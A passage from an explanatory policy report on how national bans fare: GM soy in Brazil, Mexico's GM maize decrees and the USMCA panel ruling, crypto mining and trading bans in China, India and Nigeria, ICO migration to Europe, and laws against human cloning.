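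Some of the delay in adopting GM soy had causes other than the ban. In 2009, four years after full legalisation, GM soy covered only about half of Mato Grosso's soy land and 40 per cent of Paraná's. Farmers told Franke and colleagues that they saw too little profit in switching.

The ban may also have defeated part of its own purpose. CTNBio's 1998 approval required Monsanto to monitor the fields for effects on weeds, insects and soil microbes and report every year. The court suspended the approval, but farmers in Rio Grande do Sul grew the crop anyway, without the monitoring.

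Monsanto later succeeded in charging farmers for the seed, which makes it harder to argue that the government could not find the crop. In 2004 the company agreed with seed producers and soybean crushers that farmers would pay either when they bought seed or when they delivered their harvest. By 2009 those who paid on delivery gave up 2 per cent of the crop. If a farmer claimed to be delivering ordinary soy, the mill could check with a quick test strip, and the charge rose to 3 per cent if more than 5 per cent of the load was GM. Farmers could not easily avoid the system because there were few mills.

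The government could have tested soy at the same mills. But Monsanto wanted only a small share of the harvest, while the ban required the government to destroy the harvest. Doing so would have ruined most of Rio Grande do Sul's soy farmers at once. By 2003 the ban was probably still technically enforceable, but no government was willing to accept the political consequences.

The same thing happened in Paraguay and Bolivia. In 2003 an estimated 69 per cent of Paraguay's soy land was planted with Roundup Ready varieties, reportedly from pirated seed. Its agriculture minister said that Paraguay would wait for Brazil to decide, since it depended on Brazilian roads to export its soy. Paraguay has grown GM crops legally since 2004. Bolivia's government had opposed GM crops, but it also came to allow GM soybeans that farmers had been growing from smuggled seed.

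### Mexico's two decrees

Maize originated in Mexico, where farmers still grow dozens of native varieties and save their own seed. A court order had blocked commercial planting of GM maize there since 2013. On 31 December 2020, President Andrés Manuel López Obrador issued a decree ordering government agencies to stop authorising GM maize for human consumption and to replace it completely by 31 January 2024. The decree set the same deadline for ending the use of glyphosate.

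The decree did not specify whether "human consumption" included corn fed to animals that people eat. This mattered because Mexico grows most of the white corn for its tortillas but imports yellow corn from the United States, mainly for animal feed, and more than nine tenths of American corn is GM. If the decree covered feed, Mexico had three years to find another source for most of its corn imports.

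López Obrador made the first concession in February 2023, when he replaced the decree after American protests. The new decree immediately banned GM corn in dough and tortillas, which used little imported corn. For other foods and animal feed, which used most of the imports, it told agencies to phase out GM corn but set no fixed deadline.

The United States did not accept the narrower version, and on 17 August 2023 it took Mexico to a dispute panel under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), the trade treaty that replaced NAFTA in 2020. Mexico was the largest foreign market for American corn and bought $5.6 billion of it in 2024, according to *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute* (2025), published by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which brought the case. Those sales gave American growers a strong reason to fight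 the phase-out. They also show how little the phase-out had done by then, and how much corn Mexican livestock farmers would have had to replace.

### Mexico's case and the panel's answer

Mexico argued that it could not rely on other countries' safety assessments alone, because Mexicans eat far more corn than Americans do, much of it as tortillas, which are close to the whole grain. Any harm from the GM protein or glyphosate residues would therefore be greater in Mexico, it said, and a government may choose a higher level of protection for a staple food.

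The other part of Mexico's case concerned native maize. Unlike soybeans, maize plants readily pollinate one another, and the wind carries the pollen. Imported corn arrives as whole kernels that can still grow. If some fall from a truck or a farmer sows them, the plants can cross with a native variety nearby, and farmers who save their seed may then pass the inserted gene on for years. Mexico said it had to prevent this to conserve biodiversity and to respect the rights of indigenous peoples, for whom native maize is part of their culture as well as their food. The USMCA has exceptions for both purposes.

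On 20 December 2024 the panel ruled for the United States on all seven of its claims. Six concerned the treaty's chapter on food safety and plant and animal health, and the seventh concerned market access, according to USTR's *United States Prevails in USMCA Dispute on Biotech Corn* (2024). The food safety chapter sets much the same test that Europe's national bans failed at the World Trade Organization in 2006. The panel found that Mexico had based its measures neither on international standards nor on a proper risk assessment, and it did not accept that the exceptions justified them.

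The panel accepted that Mexico was acting on its concerns in good faith, and suggested that Mexico carry out a risk assessment and discuss the results with its treaty partners. USTR's summary that Mexico's measures "are not based on science" is accurate about the legal finding but leaves this out.

Protecting native maize was also a weak argument for the dough and tortilla ban, because dough and tortillas can't grow into plants that spread pollen. Ending the use of imported corn in feed would have done more to protect native varieties, because it would have removed most of the living kernels from the country's roads and farms. However, that was the restriction Mexico could least afford.

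### From import limits to a planting ban

The treaty gave the two governments 45 days to agree on a solution. If they failed, the United States could withdraw trade benefits "of equivalent effect", according to the Wilson Center's *United States Awaits USMCA Dispute Panel Report on Mexico's Genetically Engineered Corn*. Mexico could ask the panel to reconvene if it thought the penalty was excessive.

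Mexico disagreed with the ruling but said it would comply. According to Opportimes, a Mexican business news site, the government's reason was that the same dispute system had ruled in Mexico's favour in a case about the rules of origin for cars. Mexico sells many cars to the United States, so it stood to lose more from a weak treaty than from unrestricted corn.

On 6 February 2025 Mexico declared both sets of measures ineffective. The ban on GM corn in dough and tortillas had lasted almost two years. Mexico was under other pressure besides the panel's ruling. President Trump had ordered a 25 per cent tariff on Mexican goods on 1 February and postponed it two days later. The USMCA was also due for a joint review on 1 July 2026, when each government would say whether it wanted to extend the treaty beyond 2036. With so much else to negotiate, Mexico had little reason to risk a further dispute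 over tortillas that it made mostly from its own corn.

President Claudia Sheinbaum, who succeeded López Obrador in October 2024, restricted planting instead. In March 2025 Mexico amended its constitution to describe corn as an element of national identity and to require that farmers grow it without genetic modification that crosses natural barriers to reproduction. Other uses of GM corn remain legal, subject to official evaluation. To allow planting, a later government would need two thirds of Congress and a majority of the state legislatures, so the ban is much harder to undo than a decree.

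Mexico's ban on growing GM maize is also easier to keep because, like Europe's bans on growing GM crops, it does not reduce American grain sales. If anything, it spares American growers some competition. Seed companies had no commercial GM maize in Mexican fields to protect, and Mexico had no group like the soy growers of Rio Grande do Sul, who had already planted a valuable illegal crop.

The planting ban deals more directly with the danger to native maize than the tortilla ban did, but imported GM corn can still end up in fields. Mexico still imports millions of tonnes of it as living kernels, and a farmer who sows a handful of feed corn may not know that it is GM.

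## Cryptocurrency bans in China, India and Nigeria

A cryptocurrency is digital money that no bank or government issues. Computers around the world keep copies of a shared record of who has paid whom. The software for bitcoin, the oldest and largest cryptocurrency, is free and as easy to copy as the encryption programs of the 1990s, so no country can keep it out. But mining and trading also depend on things that a government can control.

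*Mining* adds new payments to the record. Mining computers guess at a number that will complete the next batch of payments, and the first miner to find one earns newly created bitcoins. The *hash rate* is the number of guesses per second, usually given in exahashes (billions of billions of guesses). Miners need specialised machines and a lot of power. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) found that electricity made up more than 80 per cent of mining companies' running costs. An *exchange* is a company that lets customers swap ordinary money for cryptocurrency, and customers usually pay from a bank account. A government can therefore find miners through their machines and electricity use, and it can cut off exchanges by ordering banks not to serve them.

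China banned both mining and trading. India and Nigeria acted only through the banks.

### China's mining ban

On 21 May 2021 the Financial Stability and Development Committee, part of China's cabinet, announced a crackdown on bitcoin mining and trading. Provinces began ordering mines to close, and by the end of June most of the visible industry had shut down.

Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, used University of Cambridge data on miners' locations to report that China's share of the world's hash rate had fallen from 75.5 per cent in September 2019 to 46 per cent in April 2021, before the ban. The American share had risen from 4.1 to 16.8 per cent, and Kazakhstan's from 1.4 to 8.2 per cent.

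China's share of bitcoin mining fell before the ban because mining grew abroad, while the amount in China hardly changed. The whole network ran at roughly 90 exahashes per second in September 2019, of which China had about 68. In May 2021 China had 70.9, or 44 per cent of the total, according to *The Great Mining Migration* (DSHR's Blog, 2021), which took the figures from the Cambridge map. Some of the fall in China's share may also come from a change in the sample. *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* (The Block) notes that Cambridge added data from a mostly American group of miners in February 2021.

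After the ban, China's reported hash rate fell to zero in July and August 2021. In September it was back at 30.47 exahashes per second, or 22.3 per cent of the world total, and in January 2022 China's share was 21.1 per cent, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The table gives absolute figures, some of them calculated from the shares.

| Month | World (exahashes per second) | China | Outside China |
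|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 161 | 70.9 | 90 |
| August 2021 | 121 | 0 reported | 121 |
| September 2021 | 137 | 30.5 | 106 |
| January 2022 | 188 | 40 | 148 |

The May total of 161 follows from the blog's two numbers. It is consistent with the Cambridge centre's American figures, which imply a world total of about 149 in January 2021 and 120 in June, when Chinese mines were closing.

### How much mining moved abroad

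Between May and September 2021, China's mining capacity fell by 40 exahashes per second and the rest of the world's rose by 16, which suggests that 40 per cent of the lost capacity moved abroad. By January 2022, China was 31 below its May level and the rest of the world was 58 above its own, so the same calculation gives 184 per cent. No more than 100 per cent of the lost capacity can have moved, so much of the later growth abroad must have come from mining that would have started anyway.

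Mining in the United States grew from 15.7 exahashes in January 2021 to 26.2 in June, or about 2 a month. At that pace it would have reached about 41 by January 2022. It reached 71, so China's ban may account for up to 30 exahashes of the growth, almost as much as China lost.

Some of those 30 exahashes came from machines that had not been running in China. The network pays out a fixed number of new bitcoins however many miners compete, so when miners in China shut down, the remaining miners earned more and had a reason to expand. Manufacturers also sent new machines to other countries. Fortune (2021) reported in September that some machines presold early that year had gone to overseas buyers.

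Many old machines did move, however. Fourteen large mining companies took more than 2 million out of China, mostly to the United States, Canada, Kazakhstan and Russia, according to a count by the Financial Times. Two million machines would account for the 40 exahashes that China had lost by September if each made 20 trillion guesses a second, about a fifth of the rate of the best models of the time. Chinese miners were used to moving, since many took their machines to Sichuan each year for cheap hydropower in the rainy season and back to coal-powered Xinjiang when it ended. Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 to 61.1 per cent during the 2020 season.

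Kazakhstan's share of world mining more than doubled between April and August 2021, from 8.2 to 18.1 per cent, partly because the world total collapsed. Its mining capacity rose less, from about 13 exahashes per second to 22, and peaked at 27.3 in October. Then the country had repeated power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown, and the government raised taxes on miners and pursued unregistered ones. Some of the mining that had moved there therefore soon met restrictions again. By mid-2026 Kazakhstan's capacity was down to about 15 exahashes per second.

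### The miners who hid

The sudden return of Bitcoin mining in China in September 2021 is hard to believe, because miners are unlikely to have found buildings and power for 30 exahashes per second of secret capacity in a month.

The explanation lies in how Cambridge collected the data. Most miners join a *pool*, which combines their guesses and divides the rewards. Three or four pools told Cambridge which countries their members connected from, based on internet addresses. Together these pools had only 32 to 38 per cent of the world's hash rate, and all but one had started in China, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*. Miners can also appear to be in another country by connecting through a server there. Ireland and Germany together had 9 per cent of the world's reported mining in August 2021, though Cambridge knew of no significant mines in either.

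Miners normally have a reason to use a nearby server, because a slow connection can make them miss a reward. The ban gave Chinese miners a stronger reason to hide their location. CoinDesk's *China Can't Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) argues that many of them disguised it in July, kept mining, and stopped disguising it once the crackdown seemed less frightening. The Cambridge researchers largely agree, but believe the miners switched to servers inside China that offered enough protection.

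Some of the mining recorded as American in August was probably Chinese. Reported mining outside China fell by about 15 exahashes between August and September, while the world total rose by 16. *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* (South China Morning Post, 2022) puts the American share in September at 27.7 per cent, which works out to about 38 exahashes, down from 42.7 in August. Mining was becoming more profitable, so miners outside China are unlikely to have switched off that many machines.

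But hidden mining cannot explain all of China's reported decline, because the world total is estimated from how quickly miners complete each batch of payments, not from what pools report. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) noted that this total fell by 38 per cent in June 2021. In August it was still 40 exahashes below its May level. If foreign mining had not shrunk, at most 31 exahashes of Chinese mining could have been running in secret. More than half of China's industry had therefore stopped or left.

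Miners who stayed in China spread their machines over many small sites to avoid detection by power companies, used off-grid electricity, or stole power. Investigators in Jiangsu province found about 4,500 internet addresses linked to illegal mining, about a fifth of which belonged to public institutions. The mining used 260,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, a tiny fraction of what the industry used before the ban.

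### China's share in 2025 and 2026

Cambridge's mining map still ended at January 2022 when its website was archived in March 2026. Cambridge's 2025 survey placed 75.4 per cent of reported mining in the United States, but it cannot replace the map because most of the companies that answered had American operations and illegal Chinese miners had little reason to respond.

More recent estimates come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by Luxor, which sells services to miners. Hashrate Index combines pool data with data on machine sales and the software the machines run, so its figures are not strictly comparable with Cambridge's. Its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China's share at 14.1 per cent, or 145 exahashes, in the last quarter of 2025. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) gives 12.2 per cent, or 115 exahashes, for the third quarter of 2026, which places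 China third behind the United States and Russia. CryptoQuant, another data company, estimated China's share at 15 to 20 per cent in November 2025.

Sales of mining machines support these estimates. Canaan, a major manufacturer, made 2.8 per cent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 per cent in 2024, according to a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025). Miners told Reuters that Xinjiang produces more electricity than it can send elsewhere, and a source at a manufacturer said some local governments had built more data centres than they could fill. Places with spare electricity or data centres gain from mining and have little reason to look for it. In China, pressure against the ban seems to have led to lax enforcement in some provinces instead of repeal.

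China still enforces its ban, though. Philpot attributes an 8 per cent fall in Chinese mining over the year to mid-2026 partly to enforcement in Xinjiang. Bitcoin's price had also fallen by about half since October 2025, and miners almost everywhere were switching off old machines.

### What the mining ban achieved

The Chinese government gave several reasons for the ban, and the results differ among them. One reason was to save energy. Morris (2022) reports that officials called mining "extremely harmful" to China's goal of carbon neutrality. Fortune (2021) cited an estimate by the consultancy Rystad that bitcoin mining used about 1.1 per cent of China's electricity in 2020.

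China's miners now make more guesses per second than before the ban, but they probably use less electricity. Cambridge Judge Business School estimated that the average machine worldwide used 28.2 joules per trillion guesses in June 2024. At that rate, China's 115 exahashes per second take about 3.2 gigawatts, or 28 terawatt-hours a year. In mid-2021 the world's miners used about 121 terawatt-hours a year, and China's 44 per cent share was about 53. China's electricity use for mining has roughly halved, though hidden miners may run older, less efficient machines. It might well have risen without the ban, since the world's miners were using 138 terawatt-hours a year by 2024.

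The ban has worked fairly well as a way to save energy inside China, but it may have increased emissions elsewhere. The Cambridge researchers cite a 2022 study in the journal *Joule* which suggests that bitcoin's carbon footprint got worse after the ban, because miners lost access to Sichuan's hydropower and many of the places they moved to burned fossil fuels. Carbon dioxide warms the climate wherever it comes from, but China's target covers only its own emissions.

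The government also wanted to limit financial risk, because banks or local governments that lend to a cryptocurrency mine may lose their money if it does badly. The ban made it hard to raise money openly for large mines, so less of the financial system is exposed to them.

Of the ban's aims, preventing capital flight is the hardest to judge, because nobody has a good estimate of how much money leaves through mining. China limits how much money people may take out of the country, but a miner can pay for electricity in yuan, earn bitcoins and sell them abroad for dollars without asking a bank. Shutting the big mines stopped some of this. But miners who carried on in secret are already breaking the law, so they have even less reason to bring their earnings home.

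China was well placed to try to end bitcoin mining worldwide by cutting off the supply of mining machines. Three manufacturers, Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan, make more than 99 per cent of the world's machines by Cambridge Judge Business School's count, and all three began in China. But the government let them keep making and selling the machines. Canaan points out that doing so is legal even within China, which makes the domestic mining ban harder to enforce.

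### China's trading ban

China had restricted trading long before 2021. In 2013 it barred banks from dealing in bitcoin, and in September 2017 it closed the exchanges operating in the country. The exchanges moved abroad and continued to serve Chinese customers online.

On 24 September 2021 China's central bank and nine other agencies declared all business in virtual currencies illegal, though owning cryptocurrency did not become a crime. The ban covered foreign exchanges that served people in China over the internet, and the agencies warned that employees of those exchanges inside the country could face prosecution. Several large exchanges then closed their Chinese customers' accounts.

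China's ban eliminated the legal industry, but trading continued. Two people can agree a price in a chat group, then one pays by bank transfer or payment app and the other sends the cryptocurrency. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2023 that customers in China had traded $90 billion of crypto-related assets in a single month on Binance, the largest exchange, which officially did not serve them. That figure counts every trade, including bets on future prices, so it can include the same money many times, but it is still too large to come from a few enthusiasts.

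Chinese policy since then has been mixed. Hong Kong, which has its own financial rules, licenses exchanges, and its law on *stablecoins*, cryptocurrencies whose issuers promise to keep them at a fixed value in ordinary money, took effect in August 2025. Reuters reported the same month that Beijing was considering stablecoins backed by the yuan. Some in the industry took this as a sign that the mainland ban would soften, and Liu Honglin, a Chinese lawyer quoted by GulfBase, expected the government to loosen its policy on mining as well. But at the end of November 2025, the central bank met other agencies and reaffirmed the ban on trading, naming stablecoins as a particular risk.

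China has therefore made no formal concession on the mainland in either case. It lost an industry worth billions of dollars because of the bans, but the miners could not sue effectively or vote the government out, and foreign governments welcomed the business.

### India's order to the banks

On 6 April 2018 India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, told banks and other companies it supervised to stop serving anyone who dealt in virtual currencies, and gave them three months to close existing accounts. It cited concerns about consumer protection, money laundering and market integrity. Buying and selling cryptocurrency remained legal.

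The order badly hurt exchanges. Zebpay, one of the largest, stopped trading in India in September 2018, and Koinex closed in June 2019. Other exchanges found a way round it. WazirX matched buyers with sellers and held the cryptocurrency while the buyer sent rupees straight to the seller's bank account. The exchange no longer needed a bank account for customers' money, and the payment looked to the bank like any other transfer between two people.

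This substitute was available within months, but the number of people who used it is uncertain because banks could not easily tell these payments from others. The closures suggest it replaced only part of the old business. Trading with a stranger was slower, and customers could lose their accounts if their banks became suspicious.

The exchanges' trade association challenged the order, and on 4 March 2020 the Supreme Court struck it down. The judges accepted that the central bank could act against virtual currencies even before any harm occurred. But the constitution protects the right to carry on a business, so the measure had to be proportionate. In two years the central bank had not shown that any bank had suffered from dealing with the exchanges, and it had not seriously considered milder rules. The court also noted that the government had not decided whether to ban cryptocurrency or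 regulate it.

The order was still working, at least as a barrier between banks and exchanges, when a court struck it down. It failed on political feasibility, and the court had more to do with that than traders did. Some banks continued to refuse exchanges as customers afterwards, and in May 2021 the central bank had to tell them to stop citing the cancelled order.

India later used taxes to discourage trading. In 2022 it began taxing gains at 30 per cent and withholding 1 per cent of each sale. Trading on Indian exchanges fell sharply, and many customers moved to foreign ones.

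### Nigeria's order to the banks

The Central Bank of Nigeria issued a similar order on 5 February 2021. It told banks to identify customers who traded cryptocurrency or ran exchanges, and to close their accounts immediately.

Nigerians had stronger reasons than Indians to keep trading. The naira was losing value, and dollars were scarce at the official rate. Cryptocurrency let people save in something other than naira, pay foreign suppliers and receive money from relatives abroad. Many had used websites such as Paxful, which connected individual buyers and sellers, since before the order, so the first substitute was already available.

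The analytics company Chainalysis estimated that Nigerians received $2.4 billion of cryptocurrency in May 2021, compared with $684 million in December 2020, before the order. Bitcoin's price roughly doubled in between, which explains much of the increase, but the amount of cryptocurrency changing hands still seems to have grown by more than half. Chainalysis put the total for the year to June 2023 at $56.7 billion, 9 per cent more than the year before, although world trading had shrunk since the boom.

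These estimates share a weakness with the Cambridge mining data. Chainalysis locates users partly from visits to exchange websites, so it counts a Nigerian who connects through a foreign server as a foreigner. That would make the true Nigerian total higher than the estimate. The figures also include transfers of every kind and cannot show how many Nigerians would have traded without the order.

On 22 December 2023 Nigeria's central bank, under new leadership, let banks open accounts for licensed cryptocurrency companies. It said developments around the world had shown the need to regulate such companies. Banks still could not hold or trade cryptocurrency. The central bank's earlier order had kept exchanges out of the banks for almost three years, but it probably never reduced the use of cryptocurrency, if that was its purpose. It pushed customers from companies that the authorities could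 inspect to private deals that they could not.

The Nigerian government remained wary of cryptocurrency trading, however. In February 2024 it blocked the websites of Binance and other exchanges, which it blamed for the fall of the naira, and detained two Binance executives. Binance ended naira trading the next month.

### Token sales after July 2017

Companies can also use cryptocurrency to raise money. In an *initial coin offering* (ICO), a company sells newly created tokens to the public, often before it has a product. In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments, published a report on the DAO, a software-run investment fund that had sold tokens in 2016. The SEC concluded that the tokens were securities, like shares. Companies selling similar tokens to Americans would have to register the sale or qualify for an exemption.

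*Regulatory Migration to Europe* (Sharma, Bhatt and Giri, 2026) examines whether initial coin offerings (ICOs) then moved to Europe. The researchers counted monthly ICOs in eight world regions from 2014 to 2021 and compared the change in Europe after July 2017 with the average change in the other seven regions. This removes the effect of the worldwide boom in 2017 and 2018 if the boom would have added the same number of ICOs in every region.

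Europe had 109 sales in the 42 months before the report (2.6 a month) and 1,008 in the 54 months after it (18.7 a month). The average for the other regions rose from 0.5 to 2.7 a month. Europe therefore gained 16.1 sales a month and the other regions an average of 2.2, a difference of 13.9. This difference is only just statistically significant by the usual test, with a confidence interval of about 1 to 27. It fell to 5.7 when Sharma and colleagues left out Switzerland, Britain, Estonia, Malta, Cyprus and Gibraltar, where many of these companies were based.

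Most of the increase of 13.9 sales a month reflects Europe's higher starting level, because a boom that multiplies sales everywhere adds more where sales were already higher. Europe's monthly sales grew about sevenfold and those of the other regions more than fivefold, which raised Europe's share of the world total from 43 to 50 per cent. Sharma and colleagues report that the increase stays significant in models that compare proportional growth, so Europe did gain on the other regions, but by much less than 13.9 sales a month suggests.

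It is also unclear whether the sales came from the United States. If they had, North America should have fallen behind the other regions, but Sharma and colleagues ran the same test on North America and found a small relative increase of about 1.3 sales a month. A company can also register in Switzerland while its staff stay in California, and the data would usually record it as Swiss.

Other governments were acting at the same time. China banned ICOs in September 2017, and South Korea announced a ban later that month. Some of the companies that turned to Europe may have been avoiding those bans rather than the American rule, and monthly counts for whole continents cannot distinguish between these motives. Sharma and colleagues say they do not claim to have established cause and effect. Their data also cannot be used to calculate displacement, since that would require knowing how many American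 sales the SEC's report prevented.

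## National prohibitions on human cloning

Dozens of countries have outlawed producing a cloned child. There is no binding world treaty against it, but nobody has verified the birth of a cloned child anywhere. Human cloning is not known to have moved abroad in response to national bans, whereas many bitcoin-mining machines were running in other countries within months of China's ban on mining.

A clone is a genetic copy of another living thing. Identical twins are natural clones of each other, but the laws mainly concern a child who has the genes of somebody already born. The way to attempt to create such a child is *nuclear transfer*, named after the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's DNA.

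### How nuclear transfer works

1. A scientist removes the nucleus from an unfertilised egg.
2. The scientist inserts the nucleus of a body cell, such as a skin cell, from the animal to be copied, often by fusing the whole cell with the egg.
3. An electrical or chemical stimulus makes the egg divide as if a sperm had fertilised it.
4. After about a week the embryo is a blastocyst, a hollow ball of cells. The inner cells can form the body, and the outer layer forms most of the placenta.

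In *reproductive cloning*, a doctor then puts the embryo into a womb, hoping for a birth. In *research cloning*, scientists destroy the embryo by taking out its inner cells to grow stem cells, which can turn into other kinds of tissue. The two procedures are identical up to the fourth step, so a laboratory that masters research cloning has most of what it needs for reproductive cloning.

Cloning is difficult because a skin cell's DNA carries chemical marks that switch off the genes skin does not need. The egg has to reset these marks within days and often fails. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared cloned monkey embryos with fertilised ones in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*. The average level of one such mark was 30.0 per cent in the clones and 39.6 per cent in the fertilised embryos. In the clones, some genes that should be active only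 in the copy from the father were active in both copies, and the placentas were overgrown and calcified.

Biologists made frog embryos by nuclear transfer in 1952, according to *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning*. Mammals took much longer. In February 1997 the Roslin Institute, near Edinburgh, announced the birth of Dolly, a lamb cloned from an adult sheep's udder cell. She was the only one born from 277 attempts.

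### The laws after Dolly

Germany made cloning a crime in 1990. Japan followed in 2000, Australia in 2002, and Canada and France in 2004. French law treats reproductive cloning as a crime against the human species and punishes it with up to 30 years in prison.

The British government thought its 1990 law on embryos covered cloning. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that it did not, because the law defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation, and cloning by nuclear transfer involves no fertilisation. Parliament passed a separate ban within three weeks, punishable by up to ten years in prison.

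The Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, opened a treaty against cloning human beings for signature in Paris on 12 January 1998. The treaty, *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998), binds only the countries that ratify it and lets them decide whether an embryo counts as a human being. Countries have joined slowly. Denmark signed on the first day, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* lists no Danish ratification, and Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified only in 2015. A country must also join the parent convention, which Armenia did in October 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025).

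Britain did not sign. In 1999 a minister told the UK Parliament that British law already reflected the protocol's principles.

The United States has no federal ban on human cloning. President Clinton barred federal funding for it in March 1997, and the House of Representatives passed bills to ban all human cloning in 2001 and 2003. Neither passed the Senate, where members agreed on banning the cloning of babies but not the cloning of embryos for research. The Food and Drug Administration maintains that nobody may try reproductive cloning without its permission, but no court has tested that claim. Some states have their own bans.

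### The United Nations vote

France and Germany proposed a world treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. No government defended the practice, so a treaty limited to it could probably have passed. The United States, Costa Rica and many others wanted to ban research cloning as well, partly because they objected to creating embryos in order to destroy them. They also argued that a ban on births alone would be hard to enforce once laboratories had a stock of cloned embryos. Countries that allowed the research refused to accept the wider ban. In November 2003 a UN General Assembly committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question.

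The General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration in March 2005. It calls on members to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, so a government that considers research cloning compatible with both can say it complies. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*. Another 36 members were absent, so fewer than half of the 191 members voted for it. Britain voted against and said its research would continue.

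### Research cloning in Britain and South Korea

Britain had allowed research cloning under licence since 2001, and its embryo regulator granted the first licence to a team in Newcastle in August 2004. Scientists could not keep the embryos beyond 14 days. China's guidelines set the same limit. Germany and France banned research cloning. Australia did too until December 2006, when its parliament legalised the research but kept its ban on cloning babies.

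South Korea went furthest in promoting human embryo cloning for research. Hwang Woo-suk, a veterinary scientist at Seoul National University, reported in 2004 that his team had grown stem cells from a cloned human embryo. In 2005 he reported eleven more stem cell lines, matched to individual patients. The government gave him millions of dollars and the title of Supreme Scientist. In December 2005 a university investigation found that he had fabricated the 2005 results, and in January 2006 it reached the same conclusion about the 2004 paper. A court later gave him a suspended sentence for embezzlement and for breaking the law on obtaining eggs.

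The investigators found that Hwang's team had used more than 2,000 human eggs. Despite that supply and government support, the team had not produced any genuine stem cell lines from a cloned embryo. A team in Oregon produced one in 2013 without federal funding, which American law bars for such work. By then scientists could turn adult cells into stem cells without an embryo, so fewer needed cloning.

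A scientist whose country banned research cloning could therefore look for a post in one that allowed it, but there was little successful work to take there. Hwang returned to cloning animals. He co-authored *Impact of co-transfer of embryos produced by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Son, Jeong and colleagues, 2022), a dog-cloning study whose institutions include one in the United Arab Emirates.

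### Why nobody has verified a cloned child

In December 2002 the company Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl, Eve. Its founders belonged to the Raëlian movement, which teaches that extraterrestrials created life on Earth. A DNA test comparing the girl with the woman she was supposedly cloned from could have settled the question quickly, but Clonaid never allowed an independent one. Without such a test, people couldn't tell a cloned baby from any other, so a secret birth is possible, though there is no good evidence of one.

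The results in animals are a strong reason to doubt it. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Macaque Monkey Cloning by Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* (2019) describes how Chinese scientists produced the first monkeys cloned from body cells, Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua, who were born in late 2017. Axios' *Remember Dolly?* (2018) gives the number of embryos and surrogate mothers used. The table compares these numbers with those for the rhesus monkeys that Liao and colleagues tried to clone by the same method, and for the pigs in *Factors influencing the efficiency of generating genetically engineered pigs by nuclear transfer*.

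| Animal | Cloned embryos transferred | Surrogates | Born alive | Survived or healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed macaque | 79 | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| Rhesus macaque | 484 | 96 | 1 | 0 |
| Pig | 18,649 | 193 | 243 | 97 |

The rhesus monkey died within 23 hours. Seventy-five piglets were stillborn, and some of those born alive had defects such as oversized tongues. The pigs were also genetically engineered, which may have harmed some of them.

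At the success rate for long-tailed macaques, one human birth would take about 40 embryos and ten surrogates. A woman undergoing in vitro fertilisation (IVF) typically provides 10 to 20 eggs, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), so a cloner would need eggs from at least two to four women, and probably more. Human embryos might do better or worse than monkey ones. The two surviving macaques were cloned from a fetus's cells. Somebody who wanted to copy a living person would have adult cells, and the macaques that the team cloned from adult cells died soon after birth.

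Panayiotis Zavos, an American fertility specialist, claimed in 2009 that he had put 11 cloned human embryos into four women in a country he would not name, and that no lasting pregnancy resulted. If he was telling the truth, the bans had already driven an attempt abroad. At the macaques' rate of 2.5 per cent per embryo, 11 embryos would have had about a one in four chance of producing a birth.

Low success rates do not stop cloning where people accept the losses. Liao and colleagues report that between 5 and 20 per cent of cloned cattle embryos lead to live births, yet companies sell cloned cattle, horses and dogs. A fertility clinic that tried to clone people could not accept miscarriages, stillbirths and sick children as routine losses. Its doctors would risk their licences, and it would need donors, surrogates and an obstetrician, any of whom could report it. These obstacles exist even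 where no law mentions cloning.

Demand for human cloning is probably also small. Most people who cannot have a child with their own eggs and sperm can use a donor's, and those who want to replace a dead child would get a baby who had the same genes but lived a different life. But nobody has counted how many people would want a clone if cloning were safe, and the trade in cloned pets suggests that some would.

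If the laws were the main obstacle, a cloned child would most likely be born somewhere without such a law. The American states that have no ban have many well-equipped clinics, but no verified clone has come from any of them. This is only weak evidence that the laws are not the main obstacle, because the FDA's claim of authority over cloning may deter clinics in those states. The bans probably have their largest effect by keeping large companies and good laboratories from working on human cloning, which helps keep the success rate low. They have been seriously tested for only a little more than a decade, because they had little to prevent before 2013, when the Oregon team showed that cloned human embryos could develop well enough to yield stem cells.

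National prohibitions on human cloning may become harder to maintain. Liao and colleagues cloned a rhesus monkey that was healthy and more than two years old when they wrote. They put the inner cells of a cloned embryo inside the outer layer of a fertilised one, which gave the clone a normal source of placenta. They transferred 11 of these embryos into seven surrogates, which resulted in one birth. The success rate is very uncertain with so few embryos, but the method directly addresses placental defects, one of the main problems in cloning.

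For reproductive cloning there is still no first substitute on record, and no major government has made a first concession.

### He Jiankui's edited babies

The closest thing to a test of these bans was heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way the child can pass on. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. A third edited baby was born later.

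One article of China's 2003 guidelines on stem cell research banned implanting research embryos made by nuclear transfer (cloning) or by genetic modification, as the Library of Congress' *On Gene Edited Babies* (2018) shows. The guidelines set no penalties, but a separate rule on fertility clinics allowed fines of up to 30,000 yuan, about $4,300.

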